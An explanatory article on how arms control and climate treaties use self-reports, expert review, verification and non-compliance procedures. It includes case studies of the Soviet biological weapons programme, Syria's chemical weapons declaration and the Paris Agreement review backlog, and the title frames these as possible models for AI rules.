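# Reporting cycles, expert panels and review conferences in arms control and climate treaties, and their use for AI

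## How a treaty can hold governments to account without punishing them

Reporting cycles, expert panels and review conferences are ways for governments in a treaty to examine how each of them carries it out. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, each government must report every two years on its emissions and its progress towards a pledge it chose itself. Experts from other countries review the report, other governments ask questions about it, and every five years the government must make a new pledge. No court can fine it for missing the old one. Arms control treaties use many of the same procedures, and some add inspections, though under others governments have little more than each other's statements to rely on.

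Diplomats designed these procedures for weapons and pollutants, and researchers have begun to study them as models for rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Whether the procedures could suit AI depends a good deal on why they work or fail in existing treaties.

### Accountability in three steps

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions, and defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to give an account of its conduct, the forum can question that account and pass judgement on it, and the actor may then face consequences.

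Under a treaty, the actor is a government (a "party") and the forum is usually a meeting of the other parties. Bovens had the European Union in mind, where a commissioner may have to answer to a court. Treaty parties instead answer to their peers, who have a reason to question gently because each of them will be questioned later.

Publishing data does not meet the definition of accountability. A ministry that posts its emissions figures on a website is being transparent, but no one is responsible for questioning it about them, and its answers would have no consequences.

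Scholars disagree about how severe the consequence must be. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens wants at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only providing information, but he then replaces "sanction" with the milder "consequence". An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still win redress, and having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can be painful. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. Auditors, for example, expose waste and a parliament acts on it. If embarrassment in front of other governments counts as a consequence, most treaties with a reporting duty and a regular meeting hold their parties to account to some degree, but few do if only a penalty counts.

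Grant and Keohane (2004), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, keep the stronger word "sanctions" and add the condition that both sides must accept the standard of conduct and the forum's right to judge by it. Grant and Keohane therefore classify NATO's 1999 war against Serbia as coercion rather than accountability, whatever abuses provoked it. A treaty can meet this condition more easily than most dealings between states, because the government under examination has agreed to the standard.

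### Why penalties are rare

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the governments that would have to agree to a penalty clause are also the ones it could be used against. They can often withdraw, too. Article X of the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A penalty heavy enough to deter cheating may therefore also discourage states from joining, or lead members to withdraw.

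In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos coded a random sample of agreements from the UN's treaty register. About half have some provision for settling disputes, ranging from encouragement to hold friendly talks to compulsory adjudication. Formal punishment clauses appear in almost half of the economic and human rights agreements but in a much smaller share of the environmental and security ones.

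Governments submit to examination far more readily than to punishment. Université Laval's *Other codings of IEA design features*, a directory of datasets, lists two further counts that cover only environmental agreements. Bernauer and colleagues found enforcement provisions in 65 of 211 agreements (31%) and monitoring provisions in 147. Al-Abdulrazzak and colleagues looked for specific enforcement mechanisms, such as compliance committees or inspectors with a right to board ships, and found them in only 13% of 266 agreements. The two enforcement figures probably differ because it is easier to write a clause about enforcement than to set up a mechanism to carry it out. Half of the 266 agreements, however, call for periodic expert review.

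In *The New Sovereignty*, the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1995) doubted that penalties would achieve much. They argued that treaties seldom grant the power to impose sanctions, that states seldom use the power when they have it, and that it seldom works when they do. Sanctions cost the state that imposes them and generally need a great power to take the lead, so they are used unevenly, which looks unfair. Chayes and Chayes preferred persuasion and practical help, though it is disputed whether these change conduct.

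Koremenos is more optimistic about treaty design. She argues that states fit a treaty's provisions to the problem they face. When they only need to agree on a technical standard, no state gains by deviating afterwards, so a penalty would serve no purpose. When each state gains by leaving the effort to others, she expects them to delegate punishment to a third party. Free-riding and cheating are concerns in both environmental and security agreements, yet few of these agreements contain punishment clauses. That is hard to reconcile with her argument unless states expect to punish violations in some other way.

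The NPT contains no penalty clause, but states can still face penalties through other bodies. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, meaning controls on their nuclear material, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks, the Agency's board has found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The board can suspend assistance and report a state to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. This fits Koremenos's sample, where treaties with punishment provisions usually assign the task to an existing organisation.

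### The review cycle

Most treaties have a routine instead of a court. *Review Mechanisms in the Effective Implementation of International Environmental Agreements* (Victor, Greene and colleagues, 1994) describes this routine as how parties exchange and assess data and manage poor performance. A review cycle repeats the routine. Parties report, someone checks the reports, and the parties then meet and revise their commitments. Many treaties also draw on a scientific assessment before the meeting.

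The cycle starts with a self-report, in which a party describes its own conduct in an agreed format. The shared format lets readers compare one country with another, or this year with last. The report is then checked against the reporting rules, in some treaties by an expert review team. The check produces a list of gaps and doubtful figures, usually with the party's replies.

A scientific panel assesses the state of knowledge for all parties without judging any one of them. Its members can combine national figures with outside research to estimate how far the parties' combined efforts fall short of the treaty's goal. Without that estimate, governments could know that every party had kept its promises but not whether those promises were big enough.

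Both kinds of finding then go to the governments, which may meet every year or at a review conference, a scheduled meeting to examine how the parties are carrying out the treaty and to decide what comes next. At these meetings, officials with political authority ask the questions. If they agree on a text, it may contain recommendations, a request for better data or a new deadline. It is then largely up to governments at home to turn that text into a tighter schedule or a stronger pledge. The new commitment determines what the next self-report has to cover.

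The Pew Center on Global Climate Change's *MRV* (2010), a survey of measurement, reporting and verification, found much of this sequence in five quite different systems, covering monetary policy, trade, environmental performance, human rights and the ozone layer. All five combined self-reports with other information and had some form of expert review, followed by questions from other governments. The reviews themselves rarely led to penalties, and in most cases the usual response to a shortfall was technical or financial help.

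Few treaties include every step, and those that do schedule the steps at different intervals. C2ES's *Tracking Progress Under the Paris Agreement* explains that parties file a transparency report every two years and renew their pledges, called nationally determined contributions, every five. A stocktake, also held every five years, assesses collective progress without judging individual countries. The NPT has no standing scientific panel and no regular point at which parties deepen their commitments.

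Even the NPT's review schedule was partly added later. Article VIII provides for one conference five years after the treaty took effect, and for more at five-year intervals if a majority of parties ask. MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* explains that a 1995 decision established the present schedule, with three annual preparatory meetings before each conference. The Pew Center found the same pattern in other treaties, where governments include the idea of review in the text and work out the system over the following years.

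### Eight treaties

The eight treaties below differ most in who does the checking. The last column concerns matters of substance. "Consensus" means that a decision fails if any party formally objects.

| Treaty | Aim | Who reports | Who checks | How often parties meet | How they decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT, 1968) | Stop the spread of nuclear weapons; pursue disarmament; share civil nuclear technology | States without nuclear weapons, on their nuclear material | IAEA inspectors; nobody for disarmament pledges | Every five years, after three preparatory meetings | Consensus first; two-thirds vote as a last resort |
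| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC, 1972) | Ban biological weapons | All parties, yearly, through confidence-building measures (exchanges of information meant to reduce suspicion) | Nobody | Yearly, with a review conference about every five years | Consensus in practice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC, 1993) | Ban and destroy chemical weapons | All parties, on weapons and relevant industry | Inspectors of its own organisation, the OPCW | Yearly, with a review conference every five years | Consensus first; two-thirds vote possible |
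| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW, 1980) | Ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers | Parties, on compliance and under some protocols | No inspectorate; parties discuss the reports | Yearly, with a review conference about every five years | Consensus |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Ban anti-personnel mines; clear mined land | All parties, yearly | Small committees of parties; no standing inspectorate | Yearly, with a review conference every five years | Consensus in practice; votes possible |
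| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Set common rules for trade in conventional arms | All parties, yearly, on exports and imports | Nobody; a secretariat collects the reports | Yearly | Consensus first; votes possible |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Phase out substances that deplete the ozone layer | All parties, yearly, on production and trade | The secretariat, then a committee of parties | Yearly | Consensus first; two-thirds vote possible |
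| Paris Agreement (2015) | Hold warming well below 2°C | All parties, every two years, with leeway for the poorest and for small islands | Expert review teams, then questions from other parties | Yearly, with a stocktake every five years | Consensus; parties never agreed a voting rule |

At NPT review conferences, the parties look for a final document that nobody opposes, although the rules allow a vote. The draft rules in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) require delegates to make every effort to reach consensus. If a matter of substance still comes to a vote, the president must wait 48 hours before holding it. L'Orient Today reported that the 2026 conference closed without agreement on substance.

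### Verification is a separate thing

Review and verification often occur together, and writers on treaties do not always distinguish them. UNIDIR's *Verification*, a glossary entry from the UN's disarmament research institute, covers all the procedures for determining whether a state complies. Here it is more useful to define verification narrowly, as checking a party's claims with evidence that the party does not control, such as an inspection or an independent measurement. Review can rely on the party's own figures alone. For example, the Montreal Protocol's secretariat summarizes the parties' reports. According to the Pew Center, the summary addresses whether the data are complete but not their quality, so a complete report with false figures would pass.

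The NPT combines verified and unverified commitments. IAEA inspectors verify what the states without nuclear weapons declare. All parties also promise to negotiate on disarmament. That promise has no verification provisions, as NTI points out, but every review conference discusses it. The BWC has conferences and yearly information exchanges but no inspectorate.

Treaties also differ in how strongly they are verified. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including how intrusive inspections can be and whether they start automatically. START I, the US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at 58.69, while the BWC scored 18.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. The paper suggests that political conditions explain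 these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. Washington and Moscow had equal reason and equal ability to demand access to each other's weapons, which is seldom true of large groups of states. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure more than verification in the narrow sense, since the BWC has no inspectors and still scored almost 19.

Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted a larger set, the 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database of the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament institute at Uppsala University. They distinguish four levels of oversight:

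- **Verified compliance:** an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states claim.
- **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports.
- **Consultation:** parties can raise concerns, with no binding mechanism behind them.
- **No oversight:** the agreement provides for none of these.

Nearly 40% of the agreements fall into the last group, the largest of the four. There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

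The 40% figure is rough. Tefera and colleagues produced it for a research sprint, held online in April 2026. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*, more than 20 teams worked with the Centre's data for two days at the event. In their heading, Tefera and colleagues describe the figure as a share of "all regulated weapons", but they counted agreements, giving a forgotten nineteenth-century accord the same weight as the NPT. Some of the agreements are also far older than any inspectorate that could have overseen them.

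Koremenos's random sample partly supports this. Just under half of her agreements, across all four fields, have no monitoring provisions. Her disarmament agreements look better supervised, with 63% formally giving an intergovernmental organisation a role in monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the Uppsala database, in which 40% of agreements have no oversight and others have only self-reports or consultation. Some of the difference may arise because she sampled treaties registered with the UN, while the Uppsala database starts more than a century before the UN existed.

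## What states must report, and how many do

Self-report formats vary widely in how specific they are. The Montreal Protocol requires a government to state how many tonnes of a gas it imported last year, while a nuclear-armed state can meet the NPT's expectations with a few pages about its policy.

| Report | What governments supply | When | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC confidence-building forms | Laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks, laws, past weapons programmes, vaccine plants | Yearly, by 15 April | Other parties; the public only if the state agrees |
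| CWC declarations | Weapons and weapons plants on joining; industrial chemicals above set quantities | Yearly after the first | Inspectors and other parties, under confidentiality rules |
| NPT reports by nuclear-armed states | Forces, doctrine and steps towards disarmament, in figures of each state's choosing | No fixed date | Anyone |
| Arms Trade Treaty reports | Exports and imports of conventional arms | Yearly, by 31 May | Other parties; the public unless the state objects |
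| Mine Ban Treaty reports | Stockpiles, mined areas, clearance, mines kept for training | Yearly, by 30 April | Anyone |
| Montreal Protocol data (Article 7) | Production, imports and exports of each controlled substance | Yearly, by 30 September | National totals open to anyone; some details confidential |
| Paris biennial transparency reports | Emissions, progress on the national pledge, climate finance | Every two years | Anyone |

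### From tonnages to policy statements

The Montreal Protocol leaves governments the least room. Each party reports how much of every controlled substance it produced, imported, exported, destroyed or used up as raw material for other chemicals. The secretariat then calculates

consumption = production + imports − exports,

where production excludes whatever the country destroyed or used as raw material. It multiplies each tonnage by a factor for the damage that the substance does to the ozone layer. (For hydrofluorocarbons, which the protocol has covered since 2019, the factor reflects warming instead.) The sum for each group of substances can be set directly against the party's limit for that year. The arithmetic cannot expose production that a country leaves out, as happened with the gas CFC-11 in the 2010s.

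Greenhouse gases come from far more sources, so most of the figures in a Paris report are estimates. A government typically multiplies the amount of an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor for that activity. C2ES's *The Enhanced Transparency Framework* explains that all parties use the same 2006 guidelines and must justify any method of their own, though developing countries can claim some leeway. The section on the national pledge is harder to compare because each party chooses its own indicators of progress, which need not be numbers.

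CWC declarations depend on thresholds. A government must declare any factory that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now a common industrial raw material. The Arms Trade Treaty has fixed categories of weapons but lets a government report either the exports it authorised or those that took place, so an exporter and an importer can report the same deal differently without breaking a rule. Governments may also leave out commercially sensitive or national security information.

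The parties to the BWC agreed on their reporting forms in 1986. They enlarged the exchange from four areas to eight in 1991 and revised it again in 2011, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's background document *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons* (2025). The six remaining forms call for lists of laboratories and outlines of defence research but set no quantity above which states must declare a stock of dangerous organisms. Such a threshold would mean little, because a laboratory can grow a large amount of bacteria from a single vial. Daniel Feakes, who heads the four-person unit, told delegates in August 2025 that the forms were "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", according to a United Nations (2025) transcript.

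The nuclear-armed parties to the NPT have the loosest reporting format. In 2010 the review conference encouraged them to agree on a standard form. All five submitted reports under common headings in 2014, but each decided what to put under them. China has never published the size of its warhead stockpile, while the United States has done so in some years.

### How many governments file

Almost every party to the Montreal Protocol sends in its annual figures, and almost every member of the CWC has made its initial declaration. But only around half of the parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have filed reports in recent years, a smaller share than in the treaty's early days.

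*Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2026), a presentation by a policy officer at the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat, shows that states had filed 70 of the 115 annual reports due for 2025, or 61%. The figure for 2015 is 87%, and the Stimson Center's *Understanding ATT Reporting Challenges* describes a steady fall since reporting began. Much of the fall, however, reflects late filing, and recent years look worse partly because late reports have had less time to arrive. Only 54% of reports for 2017 had been filed when the parties held their next conference, but the figure has since risen to 75%. Measured at that same early point, the rate has stayed between 54% and 64% since the 2017 reports, with no clear trend. Some states never file all their overdue reports. In February 2025 the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting noted that 60% of parties had filed every annual report they owed, while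 another 18% had filed some.

BWC reporting has improved. In CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from the treaty's meetings, counts 106 returns in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. The record equals about 60% of the 189 states that are now parties, whereas fewer than half had filed in any year before 2021. The support unit had received another 108 returns by 12 September 2025. The number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025.

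States now report at nearly the same rate under the BWC and the Arms Trade Treaty, although the Arms Trade Treaty legally requires reports and BWC conferences have only urged or called upon parties to file them. A legal duty alone seems to make little difference when failing to report has few consequences.

Governments owed their first Paris reports by 31 December 2024. C2ES counted 88 at the end of that year and 100 by 2 April 2025, about half of the parties. Many developing countries reported later, and UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), a survey by the UN climate secretariat, puts their total at 91 by 5 June 2026. Only 27 of these were least developed countries or small island states. Those two groups make up about half of all developing-country parties and may report at their discretion, so many of the countries yet to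 report had no firm deadline.

The second reports are due by 31 December 2026. On 20 May, UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026) listed emissions inventories from 38 parties and no complete report. Nearly all of the 38 are countries that the 1992 climate convention classes as industrialised, and they file an inventory every April anyway. Their submissions are therefore little evidence of whether governments that first reported in 2024 or 2025 will manage to do so again.

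### Why reports are missing

Many governments have almost no staff assigned to write the report. Developing countries told the climate secretariat that they relied on a few trained officials and on foreign consultants, and that they lost expertise whenever staff left. In some countries, no law required other ministries to share their data. According to Feakes, many BWC officials also lack the authority to demand information from the laboratories and ministries that hold it. His unit polled about 60 of these officials at a workshop in 2024. About 42% had done the work for only one or two years, and almost half said they needed guidance or substantial help.

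Governments gave these explanations themselves, and a government that hopes for more funding has a reason to stress its lack of capacity. The BWC figures suggest that the lack of capacity is at least partly real. Since 2022 the support unit has run 55 training activities for 1,888 people, and reporting rose over the same period. Feakes attributes the rise to this outreach and to greater interest among the parties. Voluntary contributions paid for most of the outreach, and he warned that the gains could be reversed if the money stopped.

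Poor formats add to the work of reporting. Developing countries complained that the software for calculating emissions and the software for reporting them use different names for some categories, and small islands said that the tools suit larger emitters. Guthrie points out that simpler forms might attract more BWC returns but make each one less informative, while extra questions might bring fewer but more informative returns. Better technology does not always help. Only 8% of the latest Arms Trade Treaty reports came through the secretariat's online tool, down from 18% for 2018.

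Some governments have the information but do not want others to see it. In 2025, 65% of the states that filed BWC forms restricted them to other parties. The share of Arms Trade Treaty reports that are not public rose from 8% for 2015 to 35% for 2020 and has since levelled off at about 30%. By Nijs's figures, about 49 reports for 2025 are public so far, roughly as many as for 2015, although nearly twice as many states must now submit one. Letting states report privately may bring in governments that would otherwise not report, but it keeps those reports from the journalists and researchers most likely to read them closely.

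Governments often do not read each other's forms. In the 2024 poll, 59% of the BWC officials said they never or hardly ever looked at another country's forms, and 7% said they looked regularly. The study *BWC confidence building measures* concludes that the forms have made no meaningful difference to confidence in compliance, and attributes this partly to low participation and doubts about accuracy. A busy official can skip filling in the form, knowing that probably nobody will ask about it. In the same poll, 77% saw value in discussing the forms collectively, which the treaty's meetings do not currently do.

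The Montreal Protocol had similar trouble in its early years, when many developing countries reported late, incompletely or not at all. In the 1990s the parties adopted common data forms, so officials no longer had to work out what the secretariat wanted. A fund paid for by richer countries also began to finance a national ozone office in each participating developing country, and has renewed those grants ever since. A 1997 amendment required governments to license imports and exports of the controlled substances. Ozone officers could then take the figures from the licences, which largely solved the problem of having no power to demand them.

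In 1994 the parties decided that a developing country that received this help and still did not report its baseline data could lose its developing-country status under the protocol, and with it the later deadlines and the funding. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the offices and how much from this threat. Ozone data are also easier to collect than most. Many developing countries never produced the chemicals, so a count of imports from a modest number of traders covers nearly everything, whereas a Paris report needs data on farms, forests, factories and waste dumps.

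The Paris system has copied part of this model. By September 2024, according to C2ES, a fund for building reporting capacity had provided $168 million for 100 projects in 90 countries. But governments complained to the climate secretariat that support comes project by project, often late, and that trained staff leave when it lapses between reports. The ozone offices, by contrast, have had continuous support for decades.

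### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A full set of reports can still be false. Russia told the BWC session in August 2025 that it had taken part every year since the exchange began in 1987. In the first few of those years, the Soviet Union used its returns to conceal the largest biological weapons programme in history.

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the BWC's official texts, ratified the treaty in 1975. It had already set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Biopreparat did produce medicines and vaccines, but it also developed anthrax, plague and other diseases as weapons, alongside the military's own laboratories.

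In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory there, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for years. Such suspicions were among the reasons the parties agreed on the exchange of information in 1986. The Soviet returns that followed listed laboratories and presented their work as peaceful or defensive, but left out the weapons work and the factories kept ready to produce the agents in bulk.

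The story began to lose credibility in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a programme much larger than Western intelligence had imagined. The British and American governments raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw large fermentation vessels and chambers for testing aerosols, which their hosts insisted were for defensive or medical work.

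In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, acknowledged the programme. That year Russia admitted, on a form for past weapons programmes added in 1991, that its offensive work had continued until 1992, but it left much out. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory. Russia, Britain and the United States had meanwhile agreed on reciprocal visits, but these stopped in the mid-1990s before outsiders had seen the Russian military's main biological laboratories.

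The forms contributed almost nothing to the discovery. They gave other governments a written record of Moscow's claims, but that record was useful only after a defector provided information to compare it with.

### The protocol that would have added visits

The Soviet case and the discovery of Iraq's biological weapons after the 1991 Gulf War persuaded many governments that the BWC needed verification. Experts appointed by the parties examined 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993, and from 1995 an Ad Hoc Group negotiated a binding protocol. Its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a compromise text of about 200 pages in the spring of 2001. The text had four main elements:

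- compulsory declarations of certain facilities, such as high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants
- visits to a random selection of declared facilities, and further visits to clear up doubts about a declaration
- investigations where a party alleged a violation
- a permanent organisation to run the system

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that no redrafting would save it. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because vaccine plants and weapons plants can use the same equipment and a weapons laboratory can be small enough to hide. It also argued that visits would expose American defence research and drug companies' trade secrets. Supporters of the protocol, including many US allies, accepted that it could not prove compliance, but they thought that the risk of a visit would make cheating harder and that visitors would notice things that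 did not match a state's declaration.

The visits to Biopreparat partly support both sides. The experts left suspicious even though their hosts denied everything, so a trained visitor can evidently learn something from equipment and layout. But Pasechnik had told them where to go and what to look for, and experts on a random visit to a declared vaccine plant would have started with much less information.

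The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the negotiation. CBW Events (2025) observes that the negotiation could have continued without that rule, and several delegates wanted it to at the time. Since 2023 the parties have been discussing verification again, along with changes to the reporting forms, in a new working group. In late August 2026 the support unit was still circulating revised drafts of the group's report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

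### Syria's chemical declaration

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburbs. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, which international teams had shipped out of the country by June 2014. Like the Soviet forms, the declaration was incomplete, but this time inspectors had the right to check it.

The OPCW set up a team for that purpose in April 2014. The team interviewed officials, compared the declaration with documents, and took samples. Samples from one military research site contained ingredients of sarin and the nerve agent VX that Syria had not accounted for. When the inspectors put such findings to the government, it changed its explanation or amended the declaration. It also added a plant for making the poison ricin to the declaration. By the end of 2024 the team had opened 26 formal issues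 and resolved seven.

For more than ten years, inspectors could show that the declaration was wrong but could not establish the whole truth. The Syrian government controlled access to people and documents, and its forces used sarin again in 2017. Bashar al-Assad's fall in December 2024 changed this more than any inspection had. The new authorities promised to cooperate, and the OPCW said in 2025 that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, far more than Assad's government had declared.

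Even so, other governments knew much more about Syria than they had about the Soviet Union. Within about a year they knew that Syria's declaration had gaps, and they could ask about a particular chemical at a particular site. Nobody could have asked such a specific question based on the Soviet forms, because there were no samples to compare them with and no official whose job was to check them.

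## How reports are checked, and what follows a failure

Under the Paris Agreement, expert review teams check countries' reports. Governments nominate the experts, the UN climate secretariat picks a team for each country, and no expert may review their own country. Andorra was the first country to go through this review, in May 2024.

### One country's review

Andorra filed its report months before the deadline, and reviewers worked in the capital, Andorra la Vella, from 13 to 17 May. Before a review week like this one, the team reads the report and sends written questions, which the government should answer within two weeks, or three if the country is developing and claims leeway. Afterwards, the team sends the government a draft of the review report. The government has a month to comment, or three with leeway, and the secretariat then publishes the final version online.

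UNFCCC lists 82 reviews up to 19 May 2026, 65 of them held in the country under review. Developing countries that need leeway may instead have the team work from Bonn, where the secretariat is based. The reviews of China, Brazil and Indonesia took place there. In May 2026 reviewers assessed Niger, Burkina Faso, Malawi and Rwanda together in Kigali, and the secretariat may repeat this format for other poor or small countries.

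The team makes a recommendation when a government has not done something that the reporting rules require, and offers an "encouragement" when the rules only advise it. Many findings concern presentation. UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) sets out how teams should word them. A government that describes its climate policies in prose but leaves out the table should receive a recommendation to "provide such information in tabular format, to the extent possible".

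The guidance can be very detailed. For example, donor countries may choose to report how much of a climate loan amounts to a gift. If a donor omits the figure and explains in its report that it has none, the team does not pursue the matter. If the donor explains this only when the team asks, the team encourages it to include the explanation in the report.

Other governments then ask questions under the agreement's "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". They send some in writing and ask others at a public session during the twice-yearly climate negotiations, after the country gives a presentation. The secretariat publishes the questions and answers, and nobody issues a verdict. Andorra was one of three countries reviewed in 2024. The first such session took place in June 2025, about a year after the experts visited Andorra, and three countries took part.

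Some people who go through this procedure doubt that the last step is worth the effort. About 80 participants from 37 countries and various organisations met in Bangkok in 2025 to compare experiences. *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), published by the German development agency GIZ, summarises their views. They found the number of questions a burden in both the expert review and the session with governments. They suggested a cap on written questions and asked governments to put them with "positive vibes". One participant, however, called the sessions among the best at the negotiations because they deal with implementation. Many participants had helped to prepare their own country's report, so their complaint about the number of questions may mean that the reviewers were doing their job.

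### What reviewers may not judge

The rulebook that governments adopted in 2018 forbids reviewers from making political judgements. They may not assess whether a country's pledge, domestic policies or financial support for other countries are adequate, or question whether a developing country that claims leeway needs it. A government can therefore promise very little, report on it in full and still receive a favourable review.

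Without these limits, countries might not have agreed to a common review. Developing countries had previously faced only a lighter form of analysis, and many would probably have refused to let foreign experts grade pledges that the agreement leaves each government to choose.

The limits also affect how reviewers assess progress towards a pledge. Many developing countries promise a larger cut in emissions if they receive enough foreign funding. Under the 2026 guidance, a review team "should not assess whether the underlying conditions and assumptions were fully met" and must rely on the government's own assessment. If the government says the conditions were not met, the team assesses progress towards the larger cut only if the government asks it to.

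Reviewers also may not assess progress using the emissions projections that each country must publish, unless the target itself is defined against a projection. Even if a government's own forecast shows it missing its target by a wide margin, the team cannot count that against it.

### The backlog

Experts had carried out 84 reviews by 10 July 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), which covers the Paris Agreement's compliance committee. About 133 parties had filed a first report by then, so some 49 were still waiting for a review. The number of filed reports had reached 137 by late October, according to *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026), a dispatch from the Emirati state news agency WAM. Many countries will have had little or no time to act on comments on their first report when the second falls due at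 the end of the year.

The queue for questioning by other governments is longer. Only 49 parties had taken part by July 2026, and another 37 were due in November, which leaves 108. Only one regular negotiating session falls between November and the end of 2027, when the next round is supposed to begin. Unless the secretariat roughly triples the number of countries per session, some governments will not have been questioned on their first report when questioning on the second begins.

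Part of the problem is that the reviews depend on extra funding from governments and on experts who also have jobs at home. Lead reviewers, who head the teams, have asked governments to release their experts for the whole review, not just the review week.

Review teams also differ in how they review. UN Climate Change's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews* (2026) describes a meeting of 87 experts in Bonn in May. In this news item, the secretariat acknowledges "differing review practices" in assessing progress towards pledges, which countries frame in very different ways. The experts agreed on guidance for eight issues. They also noted that teams had been inconsistent in identifying what help a country needs, which matters to governments that use the findings to apply for funding. Countries reviewed in 2024 or 2025 may therefore have received different findings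 for the same gap, and their reports are an unreliable basis for comparison.

### A ladder of responses

An expert review ends with advice. If a government ignores it or files no report, a separate non-compliance procedure may begin. These procedures move in steps, each with more serious consequences for the government than the one before. The three best-known environmental procedures differ in how severe their strongest measures are.

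| Response | Montreal Protocol | Paris Agreement | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offer help or agree on a plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a finding | Yes | Yes, on missing pledges and reports | Yes |
| Withdraw a benefit | Yes, funding or trade | No | Yes, emissions trading |
| Impose a penalty | No | No | Yes, a tighter limit later |

#### Russia and the ozone layer

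The Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee consists of ten governments, elected by region. The secretariat or another party can refer a government to it, and a government can also report itself. The committee asks what went wrong and negotiates an action plan, usually with yearly limits on consumption or production until the country is back in compliance. The full meeting of parties then adopts the plan as a decision.

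Russia was the hardest early case. In 1995 it told the other parties that it could not stop producing CFCs, the main ozone-depleting gases, by the January 1996 deadline, and asked for more time. The committee treated this as an admission that Russia was about to break the protocol. In December the parties asked for better data and a detailed plan, and linked foreign assistance to Russia's progress. They also allowed Russia to export the gases only to a group of former Soviet republics. Russia objected to the trade restriction, but the other parties adopted the decision.

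The Global Environment Facility, a fund that pays for environmental projects, then helped Russian factories to convert, and a group of donors led by the World Bank paid producers to close. Production ended in December 2000, almost five years late. The collapse of Russian industry had already cut output, so the procedure was not the only cause. But the parties could withhold something Russia wanted until it supplied its figures, which few other treaty bodies have been able to do.

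#### The Paris committee's 208 cases

Article 15 of the Paris Agreement sets up a committee of 12 experts, who must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. The committee can open a case without anyone's permission if a party has no current pledge, misses a mandatory report or does not take part in questioning by other governments. It can also do so if a developed country fails to file its two-yearly outlook on climate finance. In these cases it may consider only whether the government met its obligation, not the content of the pledge or report.

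A badly wrong report is harder to deal with than a missing one. The committee may take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules only if the government concerned consents. In July 2026 its members were still working out what counted as significant or persistent.

The committee got its first heavy caseload in April 2025. According to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025), it opened cases on 171 parties that had not submitted a new pledge, due in February, and on 37 that had not submitted one or more mandatory reports. The agreement had only 195 parties at the time, so at least 13 must have had two of these 208 cases. C2ES counts those parties twice when it writes that 208 parties had failed to meet their obligations.

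The committee wrote to the governments, asked them to explain the delay and offered to talk. By July 2025, 23 had replied about pledges and six about reports. Four later asked for a consultation, and the committee held the talks online because it had no money to meet in person. A year later, 45 parties still had no new pledge and 14 were still missing reports.

UN Climate Change's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) presents the improvement as a result of the committee's work, but that is hard to establish. The biggest increase, 75 new pledges, came between October 2025 and March 2026, and the annual climate summit met in Brazil during that period. A government that didn't want to arrive at the summit without a new pledge had a reason to finish one whether or not it had received a letter.

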